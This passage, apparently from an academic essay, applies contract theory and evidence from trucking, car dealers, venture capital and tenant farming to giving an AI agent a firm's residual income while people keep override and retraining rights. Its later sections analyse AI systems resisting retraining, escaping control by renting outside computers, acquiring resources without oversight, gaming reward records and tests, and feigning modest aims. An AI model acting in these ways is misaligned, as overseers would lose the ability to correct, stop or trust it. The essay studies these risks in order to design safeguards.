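2. Someone who keeps the right to make those decisions cannot reliably promise to use it only when that raises total value.
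3. An agent who expects harmful interference puts less work into whatever the interference could spoil, and pays less for the income.
4. Strong pay makes many restrictions on the agent unnecessary, so strong pay, ownership of assets and freedom from direct control tend to suit the same jobs.

If all four premises hold, an owner who sells an agent the whole income will usually do better to sell control as well. But each premise is true only to some extent, so it follows only that control tends to be sold with the income.

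### Decisions that no contract can list

Grossman and Hart imagine a power station next to the coal mine that supplies it. The station's boiler works badly when the coal is impure, but coal can contain too many different impurities for the two firms to cover each one in their contract. If ash later turns out to be the problem, a station manager who also controls the mine can tell the miners to dig where the coal contains less of it. A mine manager who controls the station can have the boiler modified instead.

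Other people's decisions can also reduce an agent's income, even when the agent's own work stays the same. An insurance agent who earns a commission each time a client renews loses money if the insurer raises its prices and the clients leave. Grossman and Hart think it is very difficult to write a contract that covers every way an insurer might let its products become less competitive.

But the parties can settle some of these decisions in advance. The power station could, for example, buy only the right to choose where the miners dig. Grossman and Hart concede that this would be reasonable for any single right, and that assuming the parties can settle nothing beforehand is a very strong assumption. In their model, if a contract could fix the later decisions, the parties would reach the first-best outcome whoever owned the assets. They reply that listing every such right would cost more than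 assigning general control, which is also the reasoning behind their definition of ownership.

This premise is therefore weak for routine work and strong for open-ended work. A contract for an AI-run shop could let people close the shop if it breaks the law or loses more than a stated amount. But the contract could hardly list every fault that might make them want to retrain the system, because nobody will have thought of some of those faults.

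### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

Selective intervention means keeping the right to interfere while promising to use it only when doing so raises total value. The economist Oliver Williamson used the idea to pose a puzzle, which Klein (2006) summarises in *Another Cost of Selective Intervention*. A large firm could buy any number of small ones and interfere only when that produced a net gain, so each would be at least as profitable as it was on its own. Crémer (2010), in *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle*, adds that the merged firm could always save a little more by sharing a parking lot or a stationery supplier. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) note in *Bringing the Market Inside the Firm?* that, on this reasoning, the economy would consist of one enormous firm.

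Williamson answered that managers would not believe the promise. Grossman and Hart explain that a contract cannot make it binding, because a contract limiting the use of residual rights would have to describe the same situations that the parties had been unable to describe. So a manager who receives all of a subsidiary's profit is still not in the position of its owner. The parent company can redirect the subsidiary's equipment, or replace the manager with someone equally skilled just as the manager's early work begins to pay off.

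Crémer's *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?* (2006) describes two problems that Williamson expected after a merger. Former owners who stay on as managers take less care of the equipment, because wear and tear is costly to measure. The parent company may also buy a business at a low price by promising its former owner a good income, then use creative accounting to reduce that income. Crémer describes a model by Michael Riordan in which the parent company manipulates the accounts this way whenever it owes the manager anything.

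In Crémer's view, every solution to the puzzle depends on the principal continuing to act after signing the contract. A principal who sells the income but stays in charge may also be more tempted to interfere than an ordinary owner, because the agent, rather than the principal, loses profit when the principal makes a bad decision.

### When reputation makes the promise credible

Owners who deal with many agents, or with the same agent for years, have a reason to keep their word. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) argues that a patient superior can build a reputation for overruling subordinates only in important matters, although nobody would believe such a promise in a single encounter.

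Baker and colleagues worked out how much a reputation of this kind can support. They study relational contracts, which are informal agreements that the parties keep because they value their future dealings. In their model, a worker uses an asset that belongs to someone else, and the owner promises a bonus that no court could enforce. If either side breaks the agreement, they never make another one. They fall back on either ordinary employment or a sale of the asset to the worker, whichever produces more. The agreement can last only if

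largest bonus − smallest bonus ≤ (S − S₀)/r,

where S is the surplus in each period under the agreement, S₀ is the surplus under the better fallback, and r is the interest rate per period. The left side measures the temptation to cheat, and the right side measures what cheating would destroy. If bonuses range from 0 to 50 and r is 10%, the agreement must produce at least 5 more per period than the fallback.

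If the owner promises only to treat the worker exactly as the market would treat an independent owner, the agreement produces the same surplus as a sale. Breaking it then destroys no surplus, so the promise fails however patient the parties are. But an agreement that produces more surplus than both a sale and ordinary employment can survive, and Baker and colleagues give an example in which selective intervention works for this reason. People could therefore credibly promise to use an override right sparingly if keeping the right made the arrangement worth more than a sale and they cared enough about the future.

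Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) found in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* that reputation affects who should own what, because ownership changes each party's temptation to break a given promise. Grossman and Hart had doubted this, since reputation can help separate firms as much as divisions of one firm. In *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), Baker, Gibbons and Murphy argued that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so any delegation inside a firm rests on the boss's informal promise not to do so.

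Reputation may protect an AI agent less than it protects a person. Relational contracts work because the injured party can retaliate, for instance by leaving. Holmstrom describes the right to leave as a tool for disciplining the abuse of power. Luna cannot take its labour elsewhere. People who can retrain a system, or delete its record of a broken promise, have little to fear from it. They may still worry about their reputation with customers, employees, or other AI agents that can look up what happened.

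A principal can also make its restraint credible by making interference difficult or expensive. Under what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the agent can start a project without approval, and the principal can stop it only with great difficulty. The principal then overrules the agent when a lot is at stake and tolerates smaller disagreements. Aghion and Tirole compare this with impeaching a president or taking over a company to remove its board. A contract could similarly require people to pay an AI agent a set sum whenever they stopped it. This would discourage petty interference, but it might also make them hesitate to stop the agent when it was harming somebody else.

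### What expected interference does to effort and price

Suppose a manager buys all the future income of a workshop, but the seller keeps the right to decide how the workshop is used. The manager's effort in setting it up costs half the square of the effort, as in the earlier project, and each unit of effort will later add 10 to income if the workshop runs as planned. A manager who also had control would choose effort 10, producing an income of 100 at a cost of 50. But the seller has another business that would earn 30 from using the workshop. If the seller switched the workshop to that use, each unit of the manager's effort would add only 2 to his or her income.

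Once the manager has done the work, the seller can threaten to make the switch. As with the printer and the publisher, suppose the two sides bargain and split the gain equally. The workshop then runs as planned, but the manager's return on each unit of effort is 6, halfway between the 10 it adds under the plan and the 2 it would add if the talks failed. The manager therefore chooses effort 6, which produces income of 60 at a cost of 18, and pays the seller 39 to leave the workshop alone. That leaves the manager with 3, the most it would have paid for the income at the start. The surplus is 42 instead of 50, even though the seller never carries out the threat.

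A contract or a concern for reputation might prevent the seller from making the threat in some situations. The table shows what happens if the manager knows how likely this is but not which situation will arise.

| Chance that the seller cannot interfere | Manager's effort | Surplus | Most the manager would pay for the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 42 | 3 |
| 50% | 8 | 48 | 24.50 |
| 100% | 10 | 50 | 50 |

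How much reason the seller has to sell control along with the income therefore depends on how much the contract leaves open and how far the seller can make binding promises about what it leaves open. If the seller can't make such promises at all, keeping control costs them 8 out of a possible 50. If they can do so half the time, it costs 2. A seller who has other reasons to keep control, and values them at more than this loss, should keep it. In this example the switch is always wasteful, so the seller loses nothing by giving up the power to make it, but someone who gives up the power to stop an AI system may lose the chance to prevent harm.

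Interference does not always discourage effort, either. If the switch cost the manager 40 regardless of effort, the manager would still choose effort 10. The manager would pay only 15 for the income, but the seller would collect another 35 later, and the surplus would be the full 50. More generally, in Grossman and Hart's model, control distorts an investment only when the later decision changes how much an extra unit of that investment is worth.

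Anthropic's public shareholders paid a high price for income that other people control, but they contribute only money and have no later work to cut back. Selling the income to an agent is meant to improve the agent's work, so the workshop is the closer comparison. Even passive investors sometimes insist on control. Grossman and Hart describe a manager who needs outside money for a risky project and may have to give the investors ownership of some of the assets, because they fear the manager will otherwise divert the returns.

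### Training an AI system to expect restraint

Human managers form their own views about whether an owner will keep a promise, but a developer might train an AI system to believe that nobody will interfere. An AI manager with this false belief would pay 50 for the workshop's income and choose effort 10. It would then have to pay the seller 55 to prevent the switch, leaving it 55 worse off. The seller would have obtained first-best effort without giving up control.

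This would require fine control over what the system believes. A developer with that much control could probably train the system to want what the owner wants, and would then have no need to sell it anything. A developer might still be able to instil a single belief but not a whole set of aims, since the belief may be easier. But a capable agent that reads contracts and keeps accounts will see evidence of how owners behave. An agent that ignored this evidence would also plan badly, for example by signing a ten-year lease for a business that people were likely to close.

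A developer could also try to make the system indifferent to interference, which is one aim of corrigibility research. Such indifference is hard to combine with a residual claim, which motivates an agent by making it care about every dollar, including those it would lose if people stopped it. The system would have to care about losing income through its own mistakes but not through human intervention. Compensating the system for being stopped could reduce this conflict, provided the parties could agree on how much it would have earned.

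### Formal authority, real authority and initiative

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A board may have the right to reject any plan that its managers propose, but if it knows much less than they do, it will usually approve their plans for fear of choosing something worse. The managers then have real authority, even though the board has formal authority.

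In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and an agent each spend effort investigating a set of possible projects. If the principal learns enough, it picks the project that is best for itself. Otherwise, it accepts the agent's proposal. Let E be the chance that the principal learns enough, and b the agent's benefit from its own favourite project. The agent's research affects the outcome only when the principal doesn't learn enough, so the agent's return on that research is (1 − E)b. The agent therefore has less reason to look for a good project when the principal investigates more closely.

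Delegating formal authority reduces this problem, because the agent can then choose its favourite project whenever it finds it, and needs the principal's advice only when it doesn't. If the principal's favourite gives the agent a fraction β of b on average, the agent's return on research becomes (1 − βE)b. With E at 0.5 and β at 0.4, delegation raises the return from 0.5b to 0.8b. But the principal loses control over which project goes ahead. Whether to delegate depends on how closely the two sides' preferences match, how much the decision matters to each, and how much the principal already knows.

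This trade-off applies to finding new ideas, not to preventing known kinds of misconduct. Aghion and Tirole note that when both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, closer checking simply makes the agent behave better. People could therefore watch an AI manager closely for fraud without discouraging it from looking for better suppliers.

Aghion and Tirole also show that pay affects who has real authority. If a successful project earns B and the agent receives w of it, the principal's incentive to investigate is proportional to B − w. Raising the agent's pay from nothing to 90% of the income cuts that incentive by at least 90%, as long as the agent does not respond by doing less research. Higher pay also gives the agent more incentive to have a proposal ready. The agent therefore gets its way more often, even though the principal's formal rights have not changed.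 Aghion and Tirole use this to explain why, as the business historian Alfred Chandler observed, General Electric's head office in the 1980s ran its established businesses through strict financial targets and gave their plans little attention, but was closely involved in the high-tech businesses, where performance was harder to measure.

If the agent receives all the income, the principal has no financial reason to investigate. People might still supervise an AI agent to protect the public, but somebody would have to pay them or require them to do it. Aghion and Tirole find that principals also examine proposals less thoroughly when they have many subordinates or little time. An AI manager that makes hundreds of quick decisions could leave its supervisors without enough time to review them all. An override right can therefore remain legally intact while the people who hold it approve nearly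 everything.

### Strong pay, ownership and freedom as a package

Employers restrict what employees do partly because employees don't receive the full value of their work. Holmström gives the example of an employee who could work at home, where they could also play with their children or watch television. If the employee received the full value of what they produced, they would divide their time efficiently and need no rules. If they received only a small share, they would spend too much time on private activities, and the employer might do better to forbid those activities.

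Suppose the employee has eight hours, and each hour of work produces $25. Private activities are worth $40 to the employee for the first hour, $20 for the second, $10 for the third, $5 for the fourth, and nothing after that. The table shows the combined value of the work and the private time.

| Employee's pay for each hour of work | Employee chooses freely | Employer bans private activities |
|---|---|---|
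| $25 | $215 | $200 |
| $4 | $175 | $200 |

The ban reduces value by $15 when the employee receives the full $25 an hour, but adds $25 when the employee receives $4. Anything that makes strong performance pay unattractive, such as the employee's dislike of risk or a poor measure of performance, therefore makes restrictions more useful.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1994), in *The Firm as an Incentive System*, extend this reasoning to ownership. They argue that strong incentives, workers' ownership of assets and freedom from direct controls are complementary, so each is more worthwhile alongside the others. Holmström explains their model with sales agents, who can either make sales now or build up future sales. A high commission on current sales alone would lead agents to neglect future sales. Agents who own the long-term returns have a reason to attend to both, so the firm can safely let them sell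 other firms' products too. Employees who do not own those returns receive a fixed wage, which leaves them willing to divide their time however the firm asks. The firm also forbids them to sell for anyone else.

The link to ownership depends on the assumption that the agent can receive long-term returns only by owning the asset. People can sell a claim to distant income without selling control, as they do with shares. But an agent who buys such a claim still depends on what the people in control do over those years, so their promise of restraint matters more when the two rights are separated.

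Strong pay is a reason to lift restrictions that make up for weak incentives, such as the ban on private activities, but not those that protect other people, such as the neighbours in the earlier example. Holmström acknowledges that firms also restrict their employees for reasons other than weak incentives. An override right that guards against an AI system's unintended aims is a protective restriction, so it remains useful however well the system is paid.

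Holmström regards employment and independent contracting as two coherent systems, each better suited to some kinds of work. Baker and colleagues point out that bringing work inside a firm is sometimes efficient because it removes market incentives. People who want to keep broad powers over an AI system therefore need not see the lack of a full residual claim as a defect. They can pair those powers with weaker pay incentives, as employers do, and accept less initiative in return.

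## What human contracts show about joining and splitting the two rights

If strong pay incentives, ownership and freedom from control suit the same jobs, they should appear together in contracts. They do in some industries, but in others one party bears the profit and loss of a business while another keeps wide powers over how to run it.

### Sales agents and truck drivers

In 1984 Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein published a study of how electronics manufacturers organise their selling. Holmström summarises its findings together with those of a 1985 paper by Anderson. Firms often used both independent representatives and employees as sales agents. The representatives earned only commission and could also sell other manufacturers' products, while the employees received fixed wages and could not. Firms were more likely to use employees when an agent's performance was hard to evaluate, or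 when the job included a lot besides selling, such as helping other agents.

Pay and freedom moved together here, but Holmstrom and Milgrom designed their model to explain these findings, so the fit is not an independent test of the theory. The freedom was also narrow, since a representative could decide what else to sell but not what the manufacturer made. And a commission is a share of sales, which is less than a claim to all the profit.

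Trucking provides a better test, because a new technology changed how much firms could observe. *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2004) uses US Census surveys of 19,308 tractor-trailers in 1987 and 35,204 in 1992. Some drivers owned their trucks, while others drove a company's. Driving fast wears out a truck, but it lets the driver take a longer break and still arrive on time. Drivers who own their trucks pay for that wear. They also have the final say over how the truck is used, a convention known as "no forced dispatch", so they can refuse the return load a company's dispatcher finds for them. Baker and Hubbard quote a 1980 book by David Maister, which reports that such refusals were by far the most common complaint about owner-operators. *Incomplete Contracts and Firm Boundaries* (Dessein, 2012) models a similar problem, in which independent suppliers work hard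 to keep their own costs down but resist useful requests that would raise them.

Hardly any trucks had on-board computers in 1987, but about a fifth did by 1992. The simpler kind cost around $500 and recorded speed, acceleration and fuel use, so a company could check how its employees had driven. If drivers owned trucks partly because ownership gave them a reason to drive carefully, the computers should have made driver ownership less common. The table shows the share of trucks whose drivers owned them.

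| Usual distance from base | 1987 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 miles | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| 50 to 200 miles | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Over 200 miles | 21.1% | 13.9% |
| All trucks | 14.6% | 10.1% |

Something else could have caused this fall, so Baker and Hubbard sorted the trucks into narrow groups, such as California trucks that carried food long distances in refrigerated vans, and compared the changes in each. Driver ownership fell most in the groups that adopted the most computers. The link was strongest for long hauls, where drivers have the most opportunity to speed and rest. Short hauls showed the opposite pattern, which Baker and Hubbard attribute to a bias from grouping dissimilar hauls together. They estimate that the computers explain a quarter to a half of the total fall. Their main results use only 426 of the 3,676 groups, because the method requires each group to have both kinds of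 driver in both years.

Both rights over the truck therefore returned to the company together. The income that moved was the truck's resale value, since both kinds of driver usually earned a rate per mile or a share of the revenue from each haul. The results also suggest that companies have less reason to sell trucks to drivers when they can observe the drivers' work better. People who can check an AI system's work from its records may likewise not need to make it an owner, provided the records show whether the work was good.

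Baker and Hubbard also explain why trucking lacks a third arrangement, in which the driver owns the truck but the company decides where it goes. The company would be tempted to use the truck for hauls that are hard on the engine, because the driver would pay for the damage. Some written leases appear to give companies this power, but Baker and Hubbard call those terms a legal fiction. The terms exist for regulatory reasons, and companies let drivers leave with their trucks. People who sold an AI system a shop's profits but kept the power to run the shop would face the same temptation as the trucking company. If they kept only the power to close the shop, that power would be harder to exploit, although they could still threaten to use it.

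### Car dealers and company founders

Car dealers keep the profits of their own businesses but give up many of the decisions. *Contractual Allocation of Decision Rights and Incentives* (Arruñada, Garicano and Vázquez, 1999) studied the contracts of 23 dealer networks in Spain, which covered 99.3% of the market, and counted the rights each contract gave the manufacturer.

| Manufacturer's rights | Number counted | Average per contract | Examples |
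|---|---|---|---|
| To set the dealer's duties after signing | 16 | 14.2 | Sales targets, size of showroom, number of staff |
| To monitor the dealer | 5 | 4.1 | Inspections, customer polls, audits |
| To end the contract | 12 | 7.6 | Repeatedly missed targets, bankruptcy, change of owner |

Dealers still choose the price of each car, up to a ceiling, and how many cars to order. But the contracts give the manufacturer the right to make many of the unforeseen decisions. Arruñada and colleagues describe the manufacturer as a kind of judge who defines the dealer's duties, decides whether the dealer has met them, and imposes any penalty.

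The manufacturer also affects how much profit the dealer makes. In 20 of the networks, dealers who reached their annual sales target received a discount on every car they had bought that year. On average, the discount was 1.63% for reaching 95% of the target and 2.38% for reaching all of it. For a dealer with a target of 100 cars and a wholesale price of $20,000, selling the hundredth car would bring in about $15,000 in extra discounts. Dealers' average profits were only 0.35% to 1.1% of sales between 1993 and 1995, and most would have made no profit without the discounts. Dealers hold the residual claim to their own businesses, but the manufacturer can change the value of that claim by setting a different target.

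Arruñada and colleagues found that car dealers with larger discounts tended to face more controls, though with only 23 networks the relationship is weak. We would expect the opposite if strong incentives and freedom belong together. Manufacturers also had more rights in larger networks and in those that sold more expensive cars. They argue that careless dealers do more harm to these brands, and that their manufacturers have more reputation to lose by treating dealers unfairly. Dealers in expensive cars also earned higher returns on their sales, whereas we would expect them to be less profitable if powerful manufacturers were simply imposing worse terms.

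Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, divide the rights more finely. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Stromberg, 2003) examined 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. The contracts dealt separately with votes, board seats, the claim to the company's value, and the right to be repaid first if the company closed.

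On average, the founders would own 31% of the company and the investors 47% if the founders met every condition in the contract, or 24% and 56% if they met none. The investors had a majority of the votes in 53% of the financings, and would have had one in 69% if the founders missed all their targets. Yet the investors controlled the board in only 25% of the financings. The founders controlled it in 14%, and neither side did in the remaining 61%, usually because some seats went to outsiders whom both sides had to approve.

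Control often depended on the company's results. One contract gave the investors voting control if earnings fell below an agreed amount. In 95% of the financings, the investors' special shares converted to ordinary ones if the company sold shares to the public on good enough terms, typically at three times the price the investors had paid. The investors would then keep their claim to the income but give up most of their extra control.

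These contracts are evidence that the two rights can be divided, but none of them gives one side all the income and the other all the control. The investors who could outvote the founders typically owned about half the company as well, so they would lose money by using their votes badly. Investors also combined control with incentives, since those with majorities of both the votes and the board were more likely to make the founders' shares depend on meeting targets. The venture capital firms chose which contracts to provide, and Kaplan and Stromberg think these firms were probably better than average. The contracts list the investors' powers but don't show how often investors used them.

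### A larger share of the harvest

Car manufacturers and venture capitalists fit their contracts to the circumstances, so comparing those contracts cannot show how much a larger share of the income changes an agent's work. Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Hazard: Experimental Evidence from Tenancy Contracts*, avoided this problem by assigning shares at random. The development organisation BRAC leased plots of land in Uganda to 304 women in 237 villages, who all agreed to hand over half their harvest. After they signed, BRAC told some of them they could keep three quarters. Others still kept half but received an extra payment, which was either a fixed sum or partly a lottery. The researchers used these payments to separate the effect of a larger share from the effects of more income or more risk.

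The tenants who kept three quarters produced 60% more than those who kept half. They used more than twice as much fertiliser and grew more of the riskier crops, such as maize and tomatoes. Burchardi and colleagues attribute about half of the increase to greater use of inputs such as fertiliser and half to greater risk-taking. The extra payments had little effect on output, so the gain came mainly from the incentive of a larger share. According to the trial's registry entry, the final sample was 228 farmers in the first season and 192 in the second, and dropout was unrelated to the tenants' terms.

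BRAC remained the landlord, so the stronger incentive did not require a sale, but it did reduce BRAC's rent. For every 100 of output under the old terms, BRAC would have collected 50. Under the new terms, output would be 160 and BRAC's quarter would be 40. A landlord who cared only about rent would have to charge each tenant at least 10 in advance to make the change worthwhile. This payment is like the price of buying a firm, but smaller, and poor tenants may be unable to pay it.

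A reform in the Indian state of West Bengal gave registered tenants a larger legal share of the crop and made it harder for landlords to evict them. Abhijit Banerjee, Paul Gertler and Maitreesh Ghatak found in 2002 that the reform increased agricultural output. Burchardi and colleagues point out that one can't tell from this result how much of the increase came from each change.

The difference matters because only protection from eviction limits the landlord's control. A landlord who grants a larger share can still replace the tenant later. In principle, protection from eviction could raise or lower output. It gives tenants a reason to make improvements that take years to pay off, but it also removes a penalty for neglecting the land.

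The Ugandan experiment shows that a larger share can increase output substantially without secure tenure. But the tenants signed for only one season, so the experiment provides little evidence about investments that are slow to yield returns. Soil tests showed no sign that the tenants with the larger share had damaged the land, though damage might take longer to appear. The tenants also received better terms than they had been promised, and nobody tested how hard they would have worked if they had feared that BRAC would break its word.

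If an AI system responded to income as these farmers did, which is far from certain, people could keep the title and still get much of the benefit of a sale by giving the system a larger share.

### Conditions for keeping the rights apart

The dealers' and founders' contracts relied heavily on things both sides could check, such as sales, customer polls, earnings and whether the founder was still at the company. An AI-run shop would produce most of the same records, so people could set similar targets for it. They could also reserve the power to set new standards later, as car manufacturers do. This would help with faults nobody had foreseen, but the AI system would then depend on people not to abuse that power.

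Human agents have some protection against such abuse. European and Spanish law restrict a manufacturer's right to end a dealer's contract at will, and disputes over termination often go to court. Every dealer in a network also signs the same contract, which the manufacturer updates each year, so cheating one dealer may alarm the others. Arruñada and colleagues cite a 1996 study of American franchises by Williams, who found that franchisors ended fewer than 4% of contracts a year and were less likely to end those of successful outlets.

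An AI agent would have weaker protection than a dealer. Luna could do little to retaliate against Andon Labs and could not itself sue the company. A third party with the power to enforce the contract could help, as courts do for dealers.

The split arrangements also worked because agents could not escape the consequences of termination. A dealer who loses the contract can no longer buy new cars from the manufacturer. Under 41% of the financings that Kaplan and Stromberg studied, founders who left early would forfeit some of their shares, and about 70% barred founders from working for a competitor for a time. Truck drivers who own their trucks are in a much stronger position. As Baker and Hubbard observe, they can drive away from a dispute, whereas a company driver who quits far from base has to find another way home.

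An AI system that can run only on its principal's computers is in the dealer's position. If it could use its income to rent computers elsewhere and move its work there, it would be closer to the driver who owns the truck, and the principal could no longer stop it just by ending its contract.

The override right also includes the power to retrain the AI system, and none of these human principals had a similar power over their agents. A manufacturer can end a dealer's contract, but the dealer can then start another business with the same aims. Retraining may change the aims for which the system wanted the income, so a system that cares about those aims could have more reason than any dealer to resist.

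## What it could mean for an AI system to hold a residual claim

Economists rarely ask why a human agent wants money, because money helps with almost anything a person might want, whether that is a mortgage, a holiday or a second car showroom. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that developers typically train AI agents to pursue narrow goals, such as serving more customers. They ask what kind of record-keeping or money could serve such agents as money serves people. "Selling the firm" to an AI system could therefore mean several things, which differ in how much control they take from humans.

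### An aim, an account or property

| What people do | Who owns the profit | What the system loses in a bad month | Can people take the resources back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Train or instruct the system to maximise profit | The firm's human owners | At most, part of its score | They never gave any away |
| (b) Give it an account that grows with results | The firm's human owners | Part of what it may spend | Yes, whenever they choose |
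| (c) Let it hold property, in law or in practice | The system | Its own money | Only through a court, by force or with its agreement |

Under form (a), the system may work exactly as a buyer would. In the earlier project, which earns 200 or nothing, a system that maximised average revenue minus the cost of effort would choose effort 10. But the owner would still receive the 200 if the project succeeded and bear the loss if it failed. The owner keeps both the residual claim and the right to make decisions, except those the owner chooses to delegate.

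Effort means something different for an AI system. Hadfield and Koh note that most people dislike work, whereas developers can, at least in principle, design an AI agent's reward so that it has no incentive to shirk. The remaining cost of effort is mainly computing. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) models an AI agent whose payoff is its payment minus the cost of the computing and other resources it uses. If a developer rewarded the system for revenue without deducting the cost of computing, the system would raise its effort to 20, where the project always succeeds but computing costs 200, which is all the revenue.

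Form (b) lets the system use resources for as long as people allow it. Suppose the account receives all of the project's revenue after a fixed charge, and the system expects a 90% chance of being able to spend the money, however it behaves. Each dollar is then worth 90 cents to it. A risk-neutral system would choose effort 9, which produces a surplus of 49.5 out of a possible 50. With only a 50% chance of spending the money, it would choose effort 5, and the surplus would be 37.5. A small risk of losing the account therefore reduces effort only slightly. If people froze the account only after misconduct, the risk would also give the system a reason to behave well, or to hide its misconduct.

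Only form (c) is a residual claim in the full sense, because the system both keeps what is left over and pays for any shortfall. Hadfield and Koh discuss a legal version in which AI agents could sue and be sued, and would hold assets in their own names that a court could seize. They present this as a way to make AI agents accountable for damage, with incentives as a side effect. A system could also hold property without legal title if it alone had the password to an account. The boundary between forms (b) and (c) therefore depends on who can actually control the account as well as on the contract. If people have the right to freeze an account but cannot find or reach it, the account is effectively the system's own.

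### Selling the firm by rewriting the reward

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield interpret the sale of the firm as form (a). They argue that, to an economist, property rights are just a way to determine someone's reward. An owner's reward is the profit from using the asset, so giving an AI system "property rights" could mean giving it the reward function of the whole enterprise instead of one for a single task.

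Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a system that tags photographs on a social network. Its designer might reward it only for accurate tags, but they suggest also considering the size of the network, advertising revenue, success in recruiting staff and bad publicity. They recall that Google's software once tagged black people as gorillas. Under a reward for accuracy, this might count as just one more wrong label, but it probably hurt the company on all the broader measures because it offended widely shared values. Similarly, a news feed that maximises clicks may drive people away over the following years. "Selling" Facebook to that feed would mean making its reward depend on everything that Facebook's users, advertisers and others care about.

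Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that, in the ideal case, selling the firm to the agent is equivalent to giving a robot the true human utility function, a complete account of what people value. That covers far more than the reward function of an enterprise. In the earlier example of a project that harms its neighbours, a system with a perfect measure of the firm's profit would still choose effort 10 and cause 40 in damage. It would choose effort 6 only if somebody included the neighbours' losses in the reward.

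This kind of sale transfers no property, so people keep control over their assets. But it requires the designer to specify what people want, and the lack of such a specification is the alignment problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge this and offer the broader reward only as a direction for research.

An AI system in training also lacks one advantage that an ordinary buyer has. Someone who buys a shop receives its actual income, whether or not anyone has measured it correctly. A system in training receives a score computed from records, so it can gain by influencing the records, like the agent who inflated reported revenue. Adding more measures doesn't always help. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed than its designers could give it, because they can measure speed well but can barely measure courtesy to other drivers.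 Similarly, a reward based on a precise measure of advertising revenue and a rough measure of users' trust could make a system behave worse.

### Why the system would want the money

Giving an AI system its own money, through an account or property, poses a dilemma. If the system already wants what people want, it will do the work without being sold the residual claim, and a purchasing budget can cover any cash it needs for inventory. If it wants something else, the money will motivate it only if the money helps it get that other thing.

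In the second case, the strength of the incentive depends on how freely the system can spend. Suppose a system that runs a shop mainly wants to make more copies of itself. The right to spend the shop's profit on computing would motivate it strongly. If people allowed it to spend the profit only on shop fittings, it would have no more reason to work than a manager on a fixed wage. People therefore cannot make the account both safe and motivating for this system. Anthropic raised a related concern in 2025, when it first let an AI system run a shop. It wrote that more intelligent and autonomous systems may themselves have reason to acquire resources without human oversight.

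The dilemma assumes that "what people want" is a single thing. Zhang and colleagues point out that moral hazard can arise even if an AI agent is trained only to maximise the profits of the company that sells it. When customers pay for each token, for example, the agent has a reason to write answers that are too long. Even though the agent is perfectly aligned with the seller, its customers still need a contract that gives it a reason to be brief. But they can make that contract with the company, which already has property and responds to prices, so the AI system doesn't need property of its own.

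It also assumes that the system has a definite aim. Hadfield and Koh report that a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues found that language models behave much like textbook economic agents with consistent preferences, and that Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell disputed the stability of those preferences the same year. If a system's aims change with the wording of its instructions, nobody can predict how it would respond to owning a firm. Selling it the firm would still transfer the property, but the seller could not count on better work.

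Some systems fall between the two cases because their aims take little money to satisfy. Suppose a system values its first $10 of extra computing as much as an ordinary buyer values $200, and has no use for more. A $10 bonus for success would then lead it to choose effort 10 in the project. Success comes half the time, so the bonus would cost $5 on average and people would keep $95 of the average revenue of $100. A full residual claim would give this system another $190 after each success without making it work any harder. It would be difficult to confirm that the system's aims are this modest, since a system that wanted far more would have a reason to pretend that it didn't.

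Other systems may value profit because their developers trained them to. If such a system values profit for its own sake, form (a) provides the whole incentive. The system needs only to see the firm's accounts, and it gains nothing from holding the money unless its training made it care whose money it is. This becomes a problem if the developer finds a fault in the training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that people may have to "buy out" an advanced system, or compensate it for accepting a better reward function. A system that cared only about profit would treat a new rule against deceiving suppliers as a loss, and might act beforehand to increase the compensation needed to get its agreement.

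### When the system values profit and something else

Pinter's model, dated November 25, 2026, covers the case of a system that is partly aligned. Each firm's AI agent has A units of computing capacity and diverts b of them from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as gaming performance tests. It chooses b to maximise

m × (profit from A − b units of useful computing) + f(b).

Here f(b) is the agent's score on the unauthorised task, which rises more slowly as b grows. The other new term, m, is the average fraction of profit that survives a disaster that might strike all firms at once. If the agent diverts anything, it stops at the point where

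m × (profit from one more unit of useful computing) = ψ/(b₀ + b).

The right-hand side is the score from diverting one more unit. A larger ψ means the agent cares more about the score, and b₀ determines how quickly further diversion becomes less valuable to the agent.

People receive all the wages and profits in this model, so the agent has no residual claim. It cares about profit without receiving any, as in form (a). Pinter suggests that it might care about profit because the firm's revenue pays for the agent's computing budget, which would be closer to form (b).

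Market prices limit how much computing agents divert. If agents everywhere divert more, workers have less useful computing to work with, so firms want to hire fewer of them. Wages fall until everyone has a job again. Total profit falls too, but each remaining unit of useful computing becomes more profitable, because useful computing is scarcer and the labour that goes with it is cheaper. That gives every agent a reason to divert less. If ψ is small enough, the agents divert nothing, even if they have an aim that nobody wanted.

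The risk of a shared disaster weakens this restraint. Pinter assumes that a disaster becomes more likely as total diversion rises, for instance because an agent's unauthorised actions damage other firms' systems. The disaster destroys income but does not change the score, since an agent that has passed a test has still passed it afterwards. When agents expect a disaster, useful work is worth less to them, but the unauthorised task is worth as much as before. No single agent noticeably affects the risk, so none holds back to reduce it.

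Expectations can then be self-fulfilling. In Pinter's main example, a disaster destroys 99% of output, and the same economy can settle at any of three levels of diversion. The other columns follow from the model's equations.

| Computing diverted | Output before any disaster, compared with no diversion | Chance of disaster | Average share of profit that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99% | 14% | 86% |
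| 35% | 92% | 83% | 18% |
| 87% | 66% | 99% | 2% |

With 87% diverted, one more unit of useful computing would add about five times as much profit as it would with no diversion. Prices therefore create a strong incentive for useful computing, but the agents expect only 2% of that profit to survive. The effect depends on the assumption that a disaster would spare the agent's other aim. Pinter notes that if the score fell in the same proportion as income, expecting a disaster would no longer encourage diversion.

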